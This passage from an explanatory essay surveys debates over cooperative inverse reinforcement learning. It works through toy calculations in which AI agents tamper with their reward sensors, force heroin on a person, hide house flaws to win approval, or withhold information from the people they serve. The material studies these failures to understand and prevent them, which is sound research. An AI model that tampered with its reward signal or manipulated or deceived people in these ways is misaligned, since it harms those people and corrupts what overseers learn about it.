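But the agent can also tamper with its sensor so that it always shows a reward of 1. If the agent loses on purpose and tampers with the sensor, it will see a reward consistent with only the second function. It scores this plan at 1, so it chooses to lose.

They also proved that an agent of this kind always gives actions the same value as an ordinary reinforcement learner that maximises the signal from its sensor. This weakens the objection that such an agent is strange. At least in their setting, with one action and one reward, someone could build one without intending to build anything unusual, because the agent only has to predict the evidence accurately, including any tampering, and interpret it as though no tampering could occur.

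Their remedy keeps both distributions but forbids any action after which the two would disagree about the evidence. When they agree, B(r) and C(r) cancel in the average posterior for a utility function u:

Σ over r of B(r) × C(u) × C(r | u) ÷ C(r) = C(u)

This rule again requires conservation of expected evidence. The value of a permitted action then depends only on what the agent already believes about u and on the state the action leads to, so the agent gains nothing by rigging the sensor. A similar rule would stop Taylor's two-model agent from giving heroin, because the report has probability 1 under P and 0.44 under Q. In a simulation with 20 states, the ordinary learner always chose a state where its sensor falsely showed the maximum reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent's permitted actions led only to states where the sensor showed the true reward.

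Everitt and Hutter note that an agent with no incentive to tamper could still do so by accident. They leave open how well the result holds when the two distributions agree only approximately. They expect it to carry over to IRL but don't show that it does.

### Christiano's two conditions

According to Christiano, an agent would be manipulative only if its designers dictated its update rule directly or it used a model in which the AI's actions cause the person's preferences. He thought people would be unlikely to choose either.

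Armstrong had given an example of the first. A robot doesn't know whether to deliver a parcel to someone's home or office. Its designers define home delivery as correct if the person says "home" when asked. Armstrong expected the robot to force the person to say "home" if it could, because the trip to the office takes more energy. Christiano replied that it would be far more natural to treat what the person says as an effect of what they want.

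An example with invented figures illustrates the difference. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the person wants home delivery. Suppose also that a correct delivery is worth 1, the trip to the office is worth −0.3, and the person answers truthfully when free to answer.

| What the robot does | Score if the answer defines what is correct | Score if the answer is evidence of what they want |
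|---|---|---|
| Asks and listens | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Forces the answer "home" | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Forces a random answer, "home" 60% of the time | 0.88 | 0.60 |

In the middle column, the robot does best by forcing the answer. In the right-hand column, it does best by asking, because a forced answer is equally likely whatever the person wants and so carries no information. If the robot forced the answer, it would have to deliver to the person's home without knowing whether they wanted that.

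The last row comes from a case that Armstrong credits to Taylor, in which an AI makes someone answer at random. The robot's probability of "home" is 0.6 before the random answer and averages 0.6 afterwards, so its belief is a martingale. But if the answer defines what is correct, the robot is indifferent between rolling dice and asking, even though rolling dice leads it to deliver to the right place only 52 per cent of the time. Armstrong concluded that learning needs other properties besides conservation of expected evidence. A consistent Bayesian agent whose model treats preferences as fixed has the missing property, because it recognises that an answer it randomised is not evidence about the person.

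Christiano's second condition doesn't violate the theorem. Suppose the AI in Taylor's example believes that a dose of heroin makes people like heroin. Then a dose is worth 5, so the AI gives it. The AI has changed the fact it was going to learn about, without biasing its own beliefs. Armstrong agreed that fixing preferences beforehand would rule this out, but said that this was hard to arrange and that most proposals for learning human values failed to do it. Christiano answered that anyone already writing a causal model from preferences to observations will presumably put the preferences first. He is right about CIRL as its designers define it, but a definition can't guarantee that real people's preferences stay fixed while an AI acts on them.

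### Motives a consistent agent still has

An agent with no motive to bias its beliefs may still have a motive to interfere with people. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a more exact guarantee for agents that learn the intended reward function directly by Bayesian inference, including CIRL agents. Such an agent's only possible reason to influence the data it gets from a person is to make the data more informative about the reward. This assumes that the data affect the world only through the agent's own actions, that they carry information only about the reward, and that the reward doesn't depend on them. Armstrong's heroin model comes close to satisfying these assumptions, because the person's responses have negligible value in themselves. Real cravings fit less well, because they lead people to go out and get heroin.

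Wanting better information sounds harmless, but the same paper gives the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates someone about their preferences. Taylor's example produces something similar after one change. She assumed that the AI gets equally good information whether or not it gives heroin. Suppose instead that someone who has never tried heroin can't say anything useful about whether they like it. A first dose costs 1 in expectation. There is then a 44 per cent chance of a favourable report, after which each further dose looks worth 2.27. With n further doses available, the plan is worth

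−1 + 0.44 × 2.27 × n ≈ −1 + n

If n is 2 or more, the AI injects the person to find out whether they like it. Its belief stays at 0.40 on average. It uses one model, treats the person's preferences as fixed and is not trying to reach any particular conclusion.

Other motives concern what the person knows. In the original CIRL game, both players see the whole state of the world. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) let each player see only part of it. They asked whether an AI that shares the human's reward would ever choose an action that leaves the human less informed than another action with the same effects would. They found three reasons why it might.

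One reason for an AI to hide information from a human is that it knows something the human doesn't and can communicate it only through what it hides. This can happen even if the human plays optimally. Another reason is to find out what the human wants. A shopper who sees that one of two jackets is half price may buy it even if they prefer the other, but if the AI hides the price, their choice reveals their taste. Emmons and colleagues prove that this second reason disappears if the human plays optimally or can tell the AI their preferences.

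The last reason is that the human makes Boltzmann errors, which are more likely when the options are closer in value. A small calculation reproduces the effect. Suppose one medicine is better than another by either 2.5 or 7.5 units, with equal probability, and a Boltzmann patient with β = 1 has to choose between them. If the patient knows the actual advantage, they choose wrongly 7.6 per cent of the time when it is 2.5 and almost never when it is 7.5, and lose 0.097 units on average. If they know only that the average advantage is 5, they choose wrongly 0.7 per cent of the time and lose 0.033 units on average. An AI acting in this patient's best interest would therefore not tell them the actual advantage.

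Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception, because a human who knows the AI's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs. They also prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which the AI's policy as a whole doesn't interfere, even though single actions may. Still, many patients would object to a doctor who interfered in this way. Conservation of expected evidence limits how the AI can expect to change its own beliefs about the person, but not how it changes the person's beliefs about the world.

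### Armstrong's answer

Armstrong rejected Taylor's reconstruction outright. In his version, Q treats people as perfectly rational. This seems to contradict P's predictions only if a person must either like heroin or dislike it. Compound rewards, which depend on a condition, remove the contradiction. The condition needn't mention the AI. It could be an unrelated event that happens only when the AI forces heroin on someone.

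Armstrong's example exposes a gap in Christiano's argument. Christiano assumed that an AI which knows it can produce a response will stop treating that response as evidence. Armstrong's AI knows that forcing heroin on someone makes them seek more, but it still treats the seeking as evidence of what they want in that situation. Whether an AI discounts a response it caused depends on its human model. The AI in the third row of the table of agents discounts a drugged person's yes because, under its human model, drugged people say yes regardless of what they want. Armstrong's AI doesn't discount the heroin seeking because, under its human model, people act on their wishes even when drugged.

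Armstrong gave a cruder case in the same thread. Someone threatens a person with a gun and tells them to report that they are completely happy. Under a sensible model of humans, the person is lying, but an AI that assumes people are rational concludes that they enjoy being threatened like this. Armstrong granted that if people are assumed to be perfectly reliable, nobody can influence what they say, but he held that such an AI would still behave as if it were influencing them.

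Yet Armstrong's AI isn't manipulating anyone in the sense that Christiano and Taylor had in mind. The two kinds of agent act differently if they will never find out how the person responds. The two-model agent then has only its prior to go on, so it scores heroin at −1 and abstains, which shows that it was giving heroin to get the person's report. The AI in *Heroin model*, once it has learnt how people behave, still forces heroin on the person, because it already believes that they have the compound reward. It has nothing left to learn from the person and gains nothing by changing what they do.

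An agent has a motive to manipulate when its reason for acting depends on changing the evidence, and therefore the conclusion it will reach. It mistakenly endorses harm when its existing beliefs are wrong and make a harmful action look best. Using one model for both prediction and inference removes the two-model agent's motive to manipulate, but does not prevent mistaken endorsements. Armstrong's AI would pass Everitt and Hutter's test, because its prediction of the addict's behaviour agrees completely with its explanation of it.

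Christiano and Taylor were therefore right to reject Armstrong's initial claim that CIRL agents are under pressure to steer their own learning towards an easy reward. Armstrong was right that a person could still end up with a needle in their arm. It makes little difference to the person whether the agent had a motive to manipulate or mistakenly endorsed a harmful action, but an engineer would look for the two faults in different places. They can detect the motive by checking whether the agent's predictions differ from what its human model implies, which doesn't require knowing what people really want. This check won't detect a mistaken endorsement, because the predictions and the model still agree.

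### When the evidence has already gone wrong

Taylor conceded part of this early on, writing that if the AI has already got the person to like heroin, it will conclude that they do want it. But she argued that the AI wouldn't foresee this and so wouldn't set out to bring it about.

But another person, or an accident, might supply the first dose in her example. Suppose the drugged person then says they like heroin, a report to which the consistent agent had given a probability of 44 per cent. The agent now believes with probability 0.73 that the person likes heroin, values another dose at 2.27 and supplies it. If the person says the same again, and the agent treats the two reports as independent, its belief rises to 0.91 and it values the next dose at 4.1.

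The theorem doesn't prevent this, because it only covers averages under the agent's own predictions. The agent can't expect to be misled, but an observer who knew that drugged people always say yes could predict that a dose would always raise the agent's belief from 0.40 to 0.73.

Taylor also asked whether Armstrong was worried that bad predictions would eventually make the AI replace its model. Three replacements would all predict the addict correctly, but they produce different agents. If engineers improve only the part that predicts behaviour, they get the two-model agent. If the AI keeps assuming that people are rational and explains their behaviour with richer rewards, it becomes Armstrong's agent. If it learns that drugged people say yes regardless, it goes back to a belief of 0.40 and leaves them alone.

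Christiano called writing the right human model very difficult and doubted that it would prove possible. He said that an AI with a bad human model is doomed to perform badly, and that adding a second model for prediction didn't seem a promising fix. He thought Armstrong would do better to criticise IRL on this point, since people who work on IRL do believe they can build good enough models. Another commenter, orthonormal, reported that Hadfield-Menell knew a naive CIRL agent would go wrong with irrational people and planned to have the AI consider hypotheses about a person's reward and psychology together.

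*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* argues that more data won't supply the human model, because the AI never observes the true reward and so can't learn from within its own model how behaviour depends on it. The designer has to specify that link. The usual human models are unreliable for responses that the AI has tampered with, such as an addict's demand for more heroin after a forced injection, because these responses needn't be even roughly rational.

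## The case that the fault lies in assuming people act optimally

CIRL includes its own model of the human. A solution to the game is a pair of strategies, one for each player, and the AI interprets the person's actions as moves from the best pair. Some early critics argued that the danger comes from this interpretation, because the AI treats the person as an optimal player even when it has information showing that they aren't one.

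Their diagnosis came out of the *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*, a 2016 meeting of AI researchers in Berkeley hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Hadfield-Menell gave a talk there on designing an AI that lets people switch it off, and participants in the workshops that followed looked for cases in which CIRL would go wrong. They granted that CIRL copes with people who make random mistakes or lean slightly towards some actions. But they found three examples in which an AI still learns the wrong thing, even with an accurate model of the world and a prior that gives the best reward function some probability.

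Optimal play is difficult for people because they have to see the whole state of the world, keep track of what the AI believes, and choose the best available action, allowing for what the AI will infer from it.

### Preferences that go in a circle

People's choices are sometimes circular. Suppose that someone takes A when offered A or B, takes B when offered B or C, and takes C when offered C or A. When offered all three, they take A, B and C in the proportions 1:2:3. The AI decides which options to show them, and showing all three costs 1. It considers two reward functions equally probable:

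| Reward function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| θ1 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

An optimal player always takes the best option on offer. On that assumption, showing B and C earns 10 under either reward function, showing all three earns 9, and showing A with one of the others earns 7.5 on average. The AI therefore shows B and C. The person takes B, and the AI rules out θ1.

If the AI had shown all three options, the person would have taken C half the time, and the AI would then have ruled out θ0 instead. One time in six they would have taken A, which an optimal player would never do under either reward function. They would also have taken A if the AI had offered only A and B. So the AI could easily have discovered that its human model was wrong, but it expected less reward from the choices that would have revealed this.

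It is harder to say what the AI should have concluded, since no reward function puts A above B, B above C and C above A. The critics wanted it to stay uncertain rather than learn only from choices that happen to fit a fixed ranking. *Value Learning for Irrational Toy Models* (orthonormal, 2017) offers a stricter test. It describes a person with three inner rankings. If at least two of them put the same option first, the person takes it, and otherwise they choose at random. Such a person can have circular preferences. It is reasonable to require that the AI not bring about an outcome if all three rankings put another achievable outcome higher.

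An AI that assumes optimal play can fail this test. Take these rankings, invented for the purpose, of four options:

- A, B, C, D
- B, C, D, A
- C, D, A, B

The person chooses D over A, A over B, and B over C. An AI that observes only these choices has no evidence that anything is wrong, because they fit the ranking D, A, B, C. It will therefore give the person D rather than C, although all three of their inner rankings put C above D.

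### The puzzle and the hint

In the critics' second example, a person wants to solve a mathematical puzzle but can't without a hint. The AI knows the answer and may even know that the person is stuck. But an optimal player can solve any puzzle that has a solution, so an AI that assumes optimal play has to interpret giving up as a lack of interest.

The critics gave no figures for this case. Suppose that the AI assigns a 90 per cent probability to the person wanting to solve the puzzle, that solving it is worth 10 to them, and that giving a hint lowers the payoff by 0.1. The AI assumes that the person acts optimally, so if they want the solution, they will write it down with or without a hint. It calculates that a hint would lose 0.1 and gain nothing, so it doesn't give one. The person gives up, and the AI's probability that they wanted the solution falls to zero.

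If the AI assumes that people err 20 per cent of the time, it still reaches this conclusion, only more slowly. The probability it assigns to the person wanting to solve such puzzles falls from 0.90 to 0.69 after they give up on one, to 0.36 after two and to 0.12 after three. The AI still assigns no value to a hint, because it assumes the person is equally likely to err with or without one.

Designers could fix this example without changing the assumption of optimal play. If the game let the person write down the solution only after getting a hint, the AI would give a hint. But the designers would need to know in advance what people can't work out for themselves.

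### The house with hidden flaws

In the critics' most worrying example, an AI builds houses. It can build honestly, leaving any flaws visible, or manipulatively, hiding them. It builds a flawless house 80 per cent of the time, but it can always hide any flaws. A person then approves the house or has it torn down.

A house the person tears down is worth 0, and an honest house they approve is worth 10. The AI doesn't know how the person feels about manipulation. An approved manipulative house is worth −100 to them if they hate manipulation and 11 if they welcome it.

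The critics said that the cooperative solution is for the AI to build a manipulative house and for the person to reject it if it is flawed. Whether that is the cooperative solution depends on how many houses the AI will build, as the calculations below show. The critics gave the rewards used in these calculations but did not do the calculations themselves.

If the person rejects the one in five honest houses that have a visible flaw, an honest house is worth 8 in expectation. An optimal player who hates manipulation rejects every manipulative house and gets 0, while one who welcomes it approves and gets 11. If q is the probability that the person welcomes manipulation, a manipulative house is worth 11q in expectation, which exceeds 8 only if q is above 8/11, or about 0.73. When q is 0.5, a manipulative house is worth 5.5, so an AI with one house to build will build an honest one.

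With several houses to build, the AI may try manipulation as an experiment, because it expects the person's response to the first house to settle the question. It can then choose the better method for the rest, which is worth 11 or 8 per house, or 9.5 on average at even odds. For n houses in total, the comparison is

start with a manipulative house: 5.5 + 9.5 × (n − 1)

build honestly throughout: 8 × n

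The experiment is worthwhile if the AI has at least three houses to build. With three, it is worth 24.5, compared with 24 for not experimenting. For other values of q, the number of houses, n, must be greater than 8(1 − q) ÷ (3q). An AI that thought there was only a 1 per cent chance that the person welcomed manipulation would still try the experiment if it had at least 265 houses to build and didn't discount later rewards.

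Taken literally, the critics' rewards give 10 for any honest house that the person approves, so an optimal player would approve a flawed one too. An honest house would then be worth 10, and at even odds the experiment would be worthwhile only with eleven or more houses.

A real person who hates manipulation can't see the hidden flaws, so they approve the house. The AI had given approval a probability of zero unless the person welcomed manipulation, so it is now certain that they do. It hides the flaws in every later house and expects a reward of 11 from each, but the person's reward is −100. Ten houses give them a total of −1,000, when honest building would have given them about 80. In CIRL the AI never sees the reward, so it doesn't find out about the loss.

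Changing the human model changes the result, though not always in the direction one might expect. These figures are for a single house at even odds:

| Human model | Predicted chance that the person approves a manipulative house | Belief that they welcome manipulation, after approval | Value of a manipulative house | Value of an honest house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | 0.50 | 1.00 | 5.5 | 8 |
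| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 5.5 | 8 |
| Optimal 80% of the time | 0.50 | 0.80 | −5.6 | 6.4 |
| Can't detect manipulation, so always approves | 1.00 | 0.50 | −44.5 | 8 |

The Boltzmann model gives almost the same answer as perfect optimality. In this model, someone who hates manipulation approves a house worth −100 with a probability of about e^−100, which is effectively zero. Because the model treats serious mistakes as extremely rare, the AI is most confident in its interpretation when a mistaken approval would do the most harm.

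The cruder assumption of a fixed error rate makes the AI more careful, because it expects people who hate manipulation to give a disastrous approval one time in five. (For the 6.4 in the table, a flawed honest house that the person approves by mistake is worth nothing.) This AI loses 12 by trying manipulation on the first house. Even if it learned everything from that, it could expect to gain only 1.2 on each later house, so the experiment can't be worthwhile unless more than ten further houses follow.

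### How this agent differs from the heroin agent

The AI in *Heroin model* predicts exactly how people behave after someone forces heroin on them. The house-building AI wrongly predicts that a person who hates manipulation will tear down a manipulative house, when in fact they will approve it. It therefore expects its experiment to waste a house at worst, and relies on the person as a safeguard when they cannot act as one.

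As long as this AI assumes optimal play for both prediction and inference, it is a consistent Bayesian agent. It expects approval half the time, and its expected belief after the experiment is 0.50, the same as before. It therefore satisfies conservation of expected evidence, and it isn't trying to reach a convenient conclusion either.

Better predictions don't help the heroin agent, because its predictions are already perfect. They would help the house-building AI if it also used them to interpret the person's behaviour. If it takes into account that people approve any house whose flaws they can't see, it learns nothing from their approval and values a manipulative house at −44.5.

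But the critics were also describing an AI that knows how people really behave and still relies on the assumption of optimal play. If its designers let it use that knowledge only for prediction, it becomes the two-model agent. It is then certain that the person will approve and that approval means they welcome manipulation. It values a manipulative house at 11, so it builds one even if it has only one house to build.

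After the first few approvals, the house-building AI resembles the heroin agent. It correctly predicts that the person will approve, but attributes the approval to a reward function that gives an approved house more reward if the AI used manipulation to build it. Because this mistaken explanation fits everything it sees, the AI learns nothing further.

### An algorithm for humans who make mistakes

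One reply is that the critics asked too much of CIRL. A commenter under Armstrong's 2016 post who had worked on IRL said that such algorithms aim to learn people's shorter-term, practical preferences, not all of human value. Hadfield-Menell has described CIRL as a language for analysing possible solutions to the alignment problem, not as a solution itself. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help an AI that actually models humans as playing optimally. Wanting a hint or a sound house is also a practical preference, of the kind the commenter said IRL aims to learn.

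Malik and colleagues offered a technical reply in 2018. Their faster algorithm for CIRL games plans backwards from the end of the game. At each step the planner already knows how the AI will respond to each human action. It can therefore calculate the Q-value of each of the human's actions and keep only the best, where the older method has the coordinator consider every list of instructions:

value of an AI plan in state s = R(s) + γ × the highest Q-value among the human's actions in s

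Here γ is the discount factor. In a cooking game with two ingredients, each player can add either ingredient or do nothing. With six possible recipes, the coordinator has 3^6 × 3 = 2,187 choices per turn under the older method and 3 under the new one. With three recipes, the older method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four or more, the older method ran out of memory.

The same formula works for people who don't always choose the best action. Instead of the highest Q-value, the planner takes an average:

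value of an AI plan in state s = R(s) + γ × Σ over a of π(a | Q) × Q(s, a)

The rule π gives the probability of each human action. It can be the Boltzmann model or another rule, but the designers must know it, and it must depend on the Q-values.

Malik and colleagues tried this with simulated cooks in a task with four recipes and three ingredients. When the cook acted to teach the AI, the pair made the right meal more than 90 per cent of the time, even if the cook made Boltzmann errors. They succeeded less often when the cook ignored what the AI would infer, about 70 per cent of the time with a rational cook and about 40 per cent with one who made errors. So teaching seems to protect against random mistakes, at least in a task this small. A pilot study found some signs that real people teach a robot this way, but Malik and colleagues call it very preliminary.

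Their method deals with the random errors that the critics had already said CIRL could survive. By itself, it doesn't fix any of the three examples:

- If people usually choose the action with the higher Q-value, circular preferences would require A to be worth more than B, B more than C, and C more than A.
- The person with the puzzle fails to solve it however much they value the solution, so their Q-values don't explain the failure.
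- The homeowner doesn't know about the hidden flaws, while the algorithm requires a human with full information. If a visible flaw and a hidden one are equally bad, a rule that depends only on Q-values predicts the same response to both.

Experiments with a larger game give the critics some support. *AssistanceZero* trained assistants for a building task with eight different human models and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with human models based on PPO and AlphaZero, two reinforcement learning algorithms, did worst, which the paper attributes to modelling people as rational or Boltzmann-rational. The best were trained with piKL models, which plan ahead but stay close to choices learnt from human data. The people in these tests were simulated, and the weaker assistants were less helpful but not manipulative, so the results are stronger evidence that a bad human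 model reduces helpfulness than that it causes harm.

### Inferring reward and psychology together

In the 2016 thread, orthonormal attributed to Hadfield-Menell a plan in which the AI would estimate how probable the person's action is under each combination of a reward function and a psychology. No one in that thread worked through the three examples this way, but the house and the puzzle are simple enough to try.

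Suppose that the house-building AI starts with even odds on whether the person welcomes manipulation. It also assigns a probability of u to their being unable to detect it, whether or not they welcome it. If they approve a manipulative house, the AI can rule out only that they both hate manipulation and can detect it. The probability that they welcome manipulation rises to 1 ÷ (1 + u), and further approvals don't change it.

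Another manipulative house is worth building only if this probability is above 108/111, which requires u to be below 1/36. If the AI gives the right psychology even a 3 per cent probability, it will build honestly next whether the person approves or rejects. The experiment wouldn't change what it builds next, so it never builds a manipulative house. It avoids manipulation because it is too unsure to risk a loss of 100, without having learned how the person feels about manipulation.

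The outcome is even better in the puzzle example. With the earlier figures, the expected value of a hint is 9 times the probability that the person needs one, minus the penalty of 0.1, so the AI gives the hint if that probability is above about 1.1 per cent. If the person then solves the puzzle, the AI also learns that they wanted to.

Circular preferences are harder to fix, because no single reward function describes what a person with them wants, and the AI would need a model of that person's psychology, such as orthonormal's three inner rankings. Real people are more complicated still. orthonormal warns that the AI can't assume people choose whatever their own judgement rates highest, or that this judgement uses all the important information they have. Inferring that judgement would be far beyond CIRL.

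Someone also has to supply the list of possible psychologies. In an interview with the AI safety podcast AXRP (2020), the researcher Rohin Shah said it would be hard to specify every human bias by hand, and described an attempt to learn the biases with deep learning instead. But Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observing someone's behaviour isn't enough to determine what they want if their degree of rationality is unknown.

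## Whether behaviour can reveal which choices are mistakes

The people in the dispute disagreed about where a better model of humans could come from. An AI that infers reward and psychology together has to work out from behaviour which of a person's choices are mistakes, and Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's theorem concerns whether it can.

They use the term planner for everything that turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including skill, bias and confusion. A human model is the AI's guess at the planner. Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person as a pair (p, R), in which the planner p, applied to the reward function R, produces the person's policy π:

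p(R) = π

The AI is assumed to know the person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation, including after a forced injection, so it can learn nothing more by watching them. Its remaining task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

Behaviour can't settle how to do this, because any reward function will fit if the planner produces π whatever reward function it receives. This leaves Bayes' rule without a likelihood, since

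P(π | R) = Σ over p of P(π | R, p) × P(p)

and nobody can calculate the right-hand side without P(p), a prior over planners.

An earlier version of the paper, by Armstrong and Mindermann, includes a proof that this ignorance could make an AI lose at least half the difference between the best and worst possible results. Suppose the AI can't rule out either R or its opposite, −R. If R is right, the AI loses the difference between the best possible result and the one it gets. If −R is right, it loses the difference between the result it gets and the worst one under R, which is the best under −R. These two losses add up to the whole range from best to worst, so at least one of them is half the range or more. For example, suppose that forcing heroin on someone is worth 1 and abstaining −1, or the other way round. An AI that tosses a coin loses 1 on average in either case, which is half of the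 maximum loss of 2. No amount of observation would let it guarantee a smaller average loss.

That is a worst case, with every reward function allowed. A Bayesian agent with a good prior can do better, and a standard prior favours simpler theories among those that fit the data equally well.

### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the thing in question. In the matching prior, each extra bit of program halves the probability. They then construct three pairs that fit any policy at all:

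| Planner | Reward function | Reward for each action the person takes |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | 1 |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | −1 |
| Indifferent: acts the same way whatever the reward | 0 for everything | 0 |

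These pairs are useless as accounts of what someone wants. In each row, the person gets the same reward per action whether or not the AI forces heroin on them, so none of the three pairs gives the AI a reason not to force it.

Yet the pairs in the table are about as simple as an explanation can be. A program for any pair that fits the policy becomes a program for the policy itself if we add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. The pair therefore can't be much simpler than the policy. Each pair in the table consists of the policy's own program plus a few lines, so it is close to the minimum.

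A sensible pair, such as "mildly averse to heroin, but overridden by the drug", must describe where the person goes wrong. If that takes 100 more bits, roughly a dozen characters of text, the prior odds against the sensible pair are about 10^30 to one. All the pairs predict the policy perfectly, so no observation changes those odds.

Even if the AI's designers excluded the three useless pairs by hand, every sensible pair would still have a double, with the reward function negated and a planner that treats each reward function as the sensible planner would treat its negative. In the double of the sensible account of heroin, a person mildly likes the drug but avoids it when left alone, because they act against their own interests. Under the scoring in *Heroin model*, an AI that believed this would force heroin on them. The descriptions of the two pairs differ by a couple of minus signs. Even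 a ten-bit difference in length would change the odds by a factor of only about 1,000, and nothing ensures that the difference favours the right pair.

Mindermann and Armstrong prove that, in any programming language where operations such as negation are short, the useless pairs are close to the simplest and doubles are about as simple as the originals. They only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complicated. The conjecture can't hold for every language, because someone could design one in which the sensible pair is written as the single symbol 0.

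The arguments for the conjecture are reasonable but informal. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible planner has to include this bias, called anchoring, specify its size in every situation, and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. A sensible pair therefore seems to contain a lot of information that isn't in the policy.

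One objection is that human biases might have a compact explanation, perhaps that people make the best use of limited computing power in the kind of environment their ancestors lived in. Mindermann and Armstrong grant that this could in theory supply a prior over planners, but they consider it extremely difficult in practice and point out that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. If the conjecture is false, a preference for simplicity might rule out the three useless pairs, but it still couldn't distinguish a sensible pair from its double.

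### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

People often agree about each other's mistakes. The theorem applies to them as much as to an AI, so Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people share assumptions about wants and mistakes that they didn't learn from observation. These "normative assumptions" favour one pair of wants and mistakes over another even though both produce the same behaviour.

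Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of someone who misspells a word at a spelling bee, curses, calls themselves an idiot, blushes and looks at the floor. These reactions are also behaviour, and an AI can fit them to any reward function. They are evidence of a mistake only if the AI assumes that shame and regret indicate something about what the person wanted. That assumption needs limits, because an AI that tried to minimise signs of shame could do so in unpleasant ways. But a few assumptions of this kind could help a lot. Simplicity then becomes useful again, because it is simpler to suppose that most embarrassment means much the same thing than to interpret each blush separately.

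An AI can therefore learn a better human model from behaviour, but only if someone first gives it an assumption about which behaviour is evidence of a mistake. This supports Christiano's view that the result depends on the human model, and Armstrong's view that more observation won't produce a good one. In the heroin case, the assumption might be that people who repeatedly regret taking a drug didn't really want it. That seems right for many addicts, but it would be wrong for someone who is ashamed of a harmless pleasure.

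### A bias that behaviour doesn't reveal

The theorem allows some absurd planners, but the problem can remain even with a short list of realistic ones. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a case with only two kinds of person, one biased and one not. An observer who sees only a person's actions can't tell which kind that person is.

The person chooses repeatedly among several options, each with its own fixed chance of success. This setting is called a bandit, after the one-armed bandits in casinos. At each turn, the person draws a plausible success rate for every option from their current beliefs, takes the option with the highest draw, and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The unbiased person sees every outcome correctly. The biased one perceives a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. An option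 that really succeeds with probability μ then appears to succeed with probability

ν = u × μ + v × (1 − μ)

In one of the simulations, u is 0.75 and v is 0.15. Four options with true success rates of 0.20, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.35 look to the biased person like options with rates of 0.27, 0.45, 0.51 and 0.36. An unbiased person in a world where those were the true rates would have the same experiences with the same probabilities, and so would be equally likely to form the same beliefs and make the same choices. However long the observer watches, every record of actions is equally likely under both explanations, so the observer's posterior stays equal to the prior.

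Biechy and colleagues tested this with simulated users. Standard classifiers identified the type of user correctly about 50 per cent of the time, even when given 800 rounds. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, scored between 48.8 and 50.7 per cent.

A bias of this kind is often harmless. If u is greater than v, the best option still looks best, and the person ends up favouring it. If u is smaller than v, the order reverses. With u at 0.30 and v at 0.80, an option that succeeds 60 per cent of the time appears to succeed 50 per cent of the time, while one that succeeds 20 per cent of the time appears to succeed 70 per cent. An AI that assumes this person is unbiased will help them get the worse option. This case resembles the anti-rational planner, but it requires only that the person misperceive results.

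The observer can't tell which type of user it faces because it doesn't know how often the options actually succeed. In the simulations, an observer who could see the true outcomes did learn the user's type. That is encouraging where others can check success, such as whether a medicine lowered a fever. It helps less with heroin, because the dispute is over what counts as success for the person.

### Making choices fail on purpose

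The proof covers a fixed bias, in which the chance of misperceiving a result never changes. Confirmation bias instead grows with the person's confidence. In one version that Biechy and colleagues simulated, a person who expects an option to succeed half the time perceives 75 per cent of its failures as successes. That share rises to 99 per cent for someone who expects the option to succeed 90 per cent of the time.

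Biechy and colleagues prove that, under certain starting beliefs, a person like this has a positive probability of choosing an inferior option for ever. In a simulation, users started out optimistic about an option that succeeded half the time, although another succeeded 80 per cent of the time. They became locked into the worse option in 1,824 of 4,000 runs. By round 1,000, the biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones.

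Whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching remains an open question. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can detect it by intervening to make the user's favourite option fail repeatedly. In their test, the user starts out expecting the option to succeed five times in six. After 16 failures in a row, an unbiased user expects success 5 times in 22 and usually switches to another option. A biased user who perceived all 16 as successes expects success 21 times in 22 and keeps choosing the same option.

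When the observer also forced the user to keep choosing the option, this test took about 16 rounds to identify 95 per cent of users correctly. The guaranteed upper limit for this forced version was 260 rounds. A gentler version, which interferes only when the user picks the option freely, took 27 rounds but imposed fewer failures on unbiased users, an average of 9.6 compared with 16.1.

These figures come from a very strong bias, under which users at the start of the test perceived more than 999 in every 1,000 failures as successes. When a weaker bias reduced that share to about 89 per cent, the gentler test didn't reach the same accuracy within 600 rounds, while the forced test reached it in about 24. Biechy and colleagues did not test any people, but they also had Qwen3-4B play the user. When it was 83 per cent confident of success, it reported 35 per cent of failures as successes, a much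 weaker distortion.

The method also fails for some fixed biases. A pessimist, for example, may overlook some successes but never mistake a failure for a success. Such a person sees forced failures the same way an unbiased person does, and Biechy and colleagues prove that in this case even deliberate failures reveal nothing.

They acknowledge that sixteen failures in a row would frustrate people and destroy their trust, and that people without the bias would suffer for nothing. They want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes and would allow such tests only when people consent and the stakes are low. A person who persists after repeated failures may also be right, for instance because they know the option usually works. With heroin, the observer may not know what counts as a failure, since a person could want the drug for its own sake.

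### Two accounts of the same smokers

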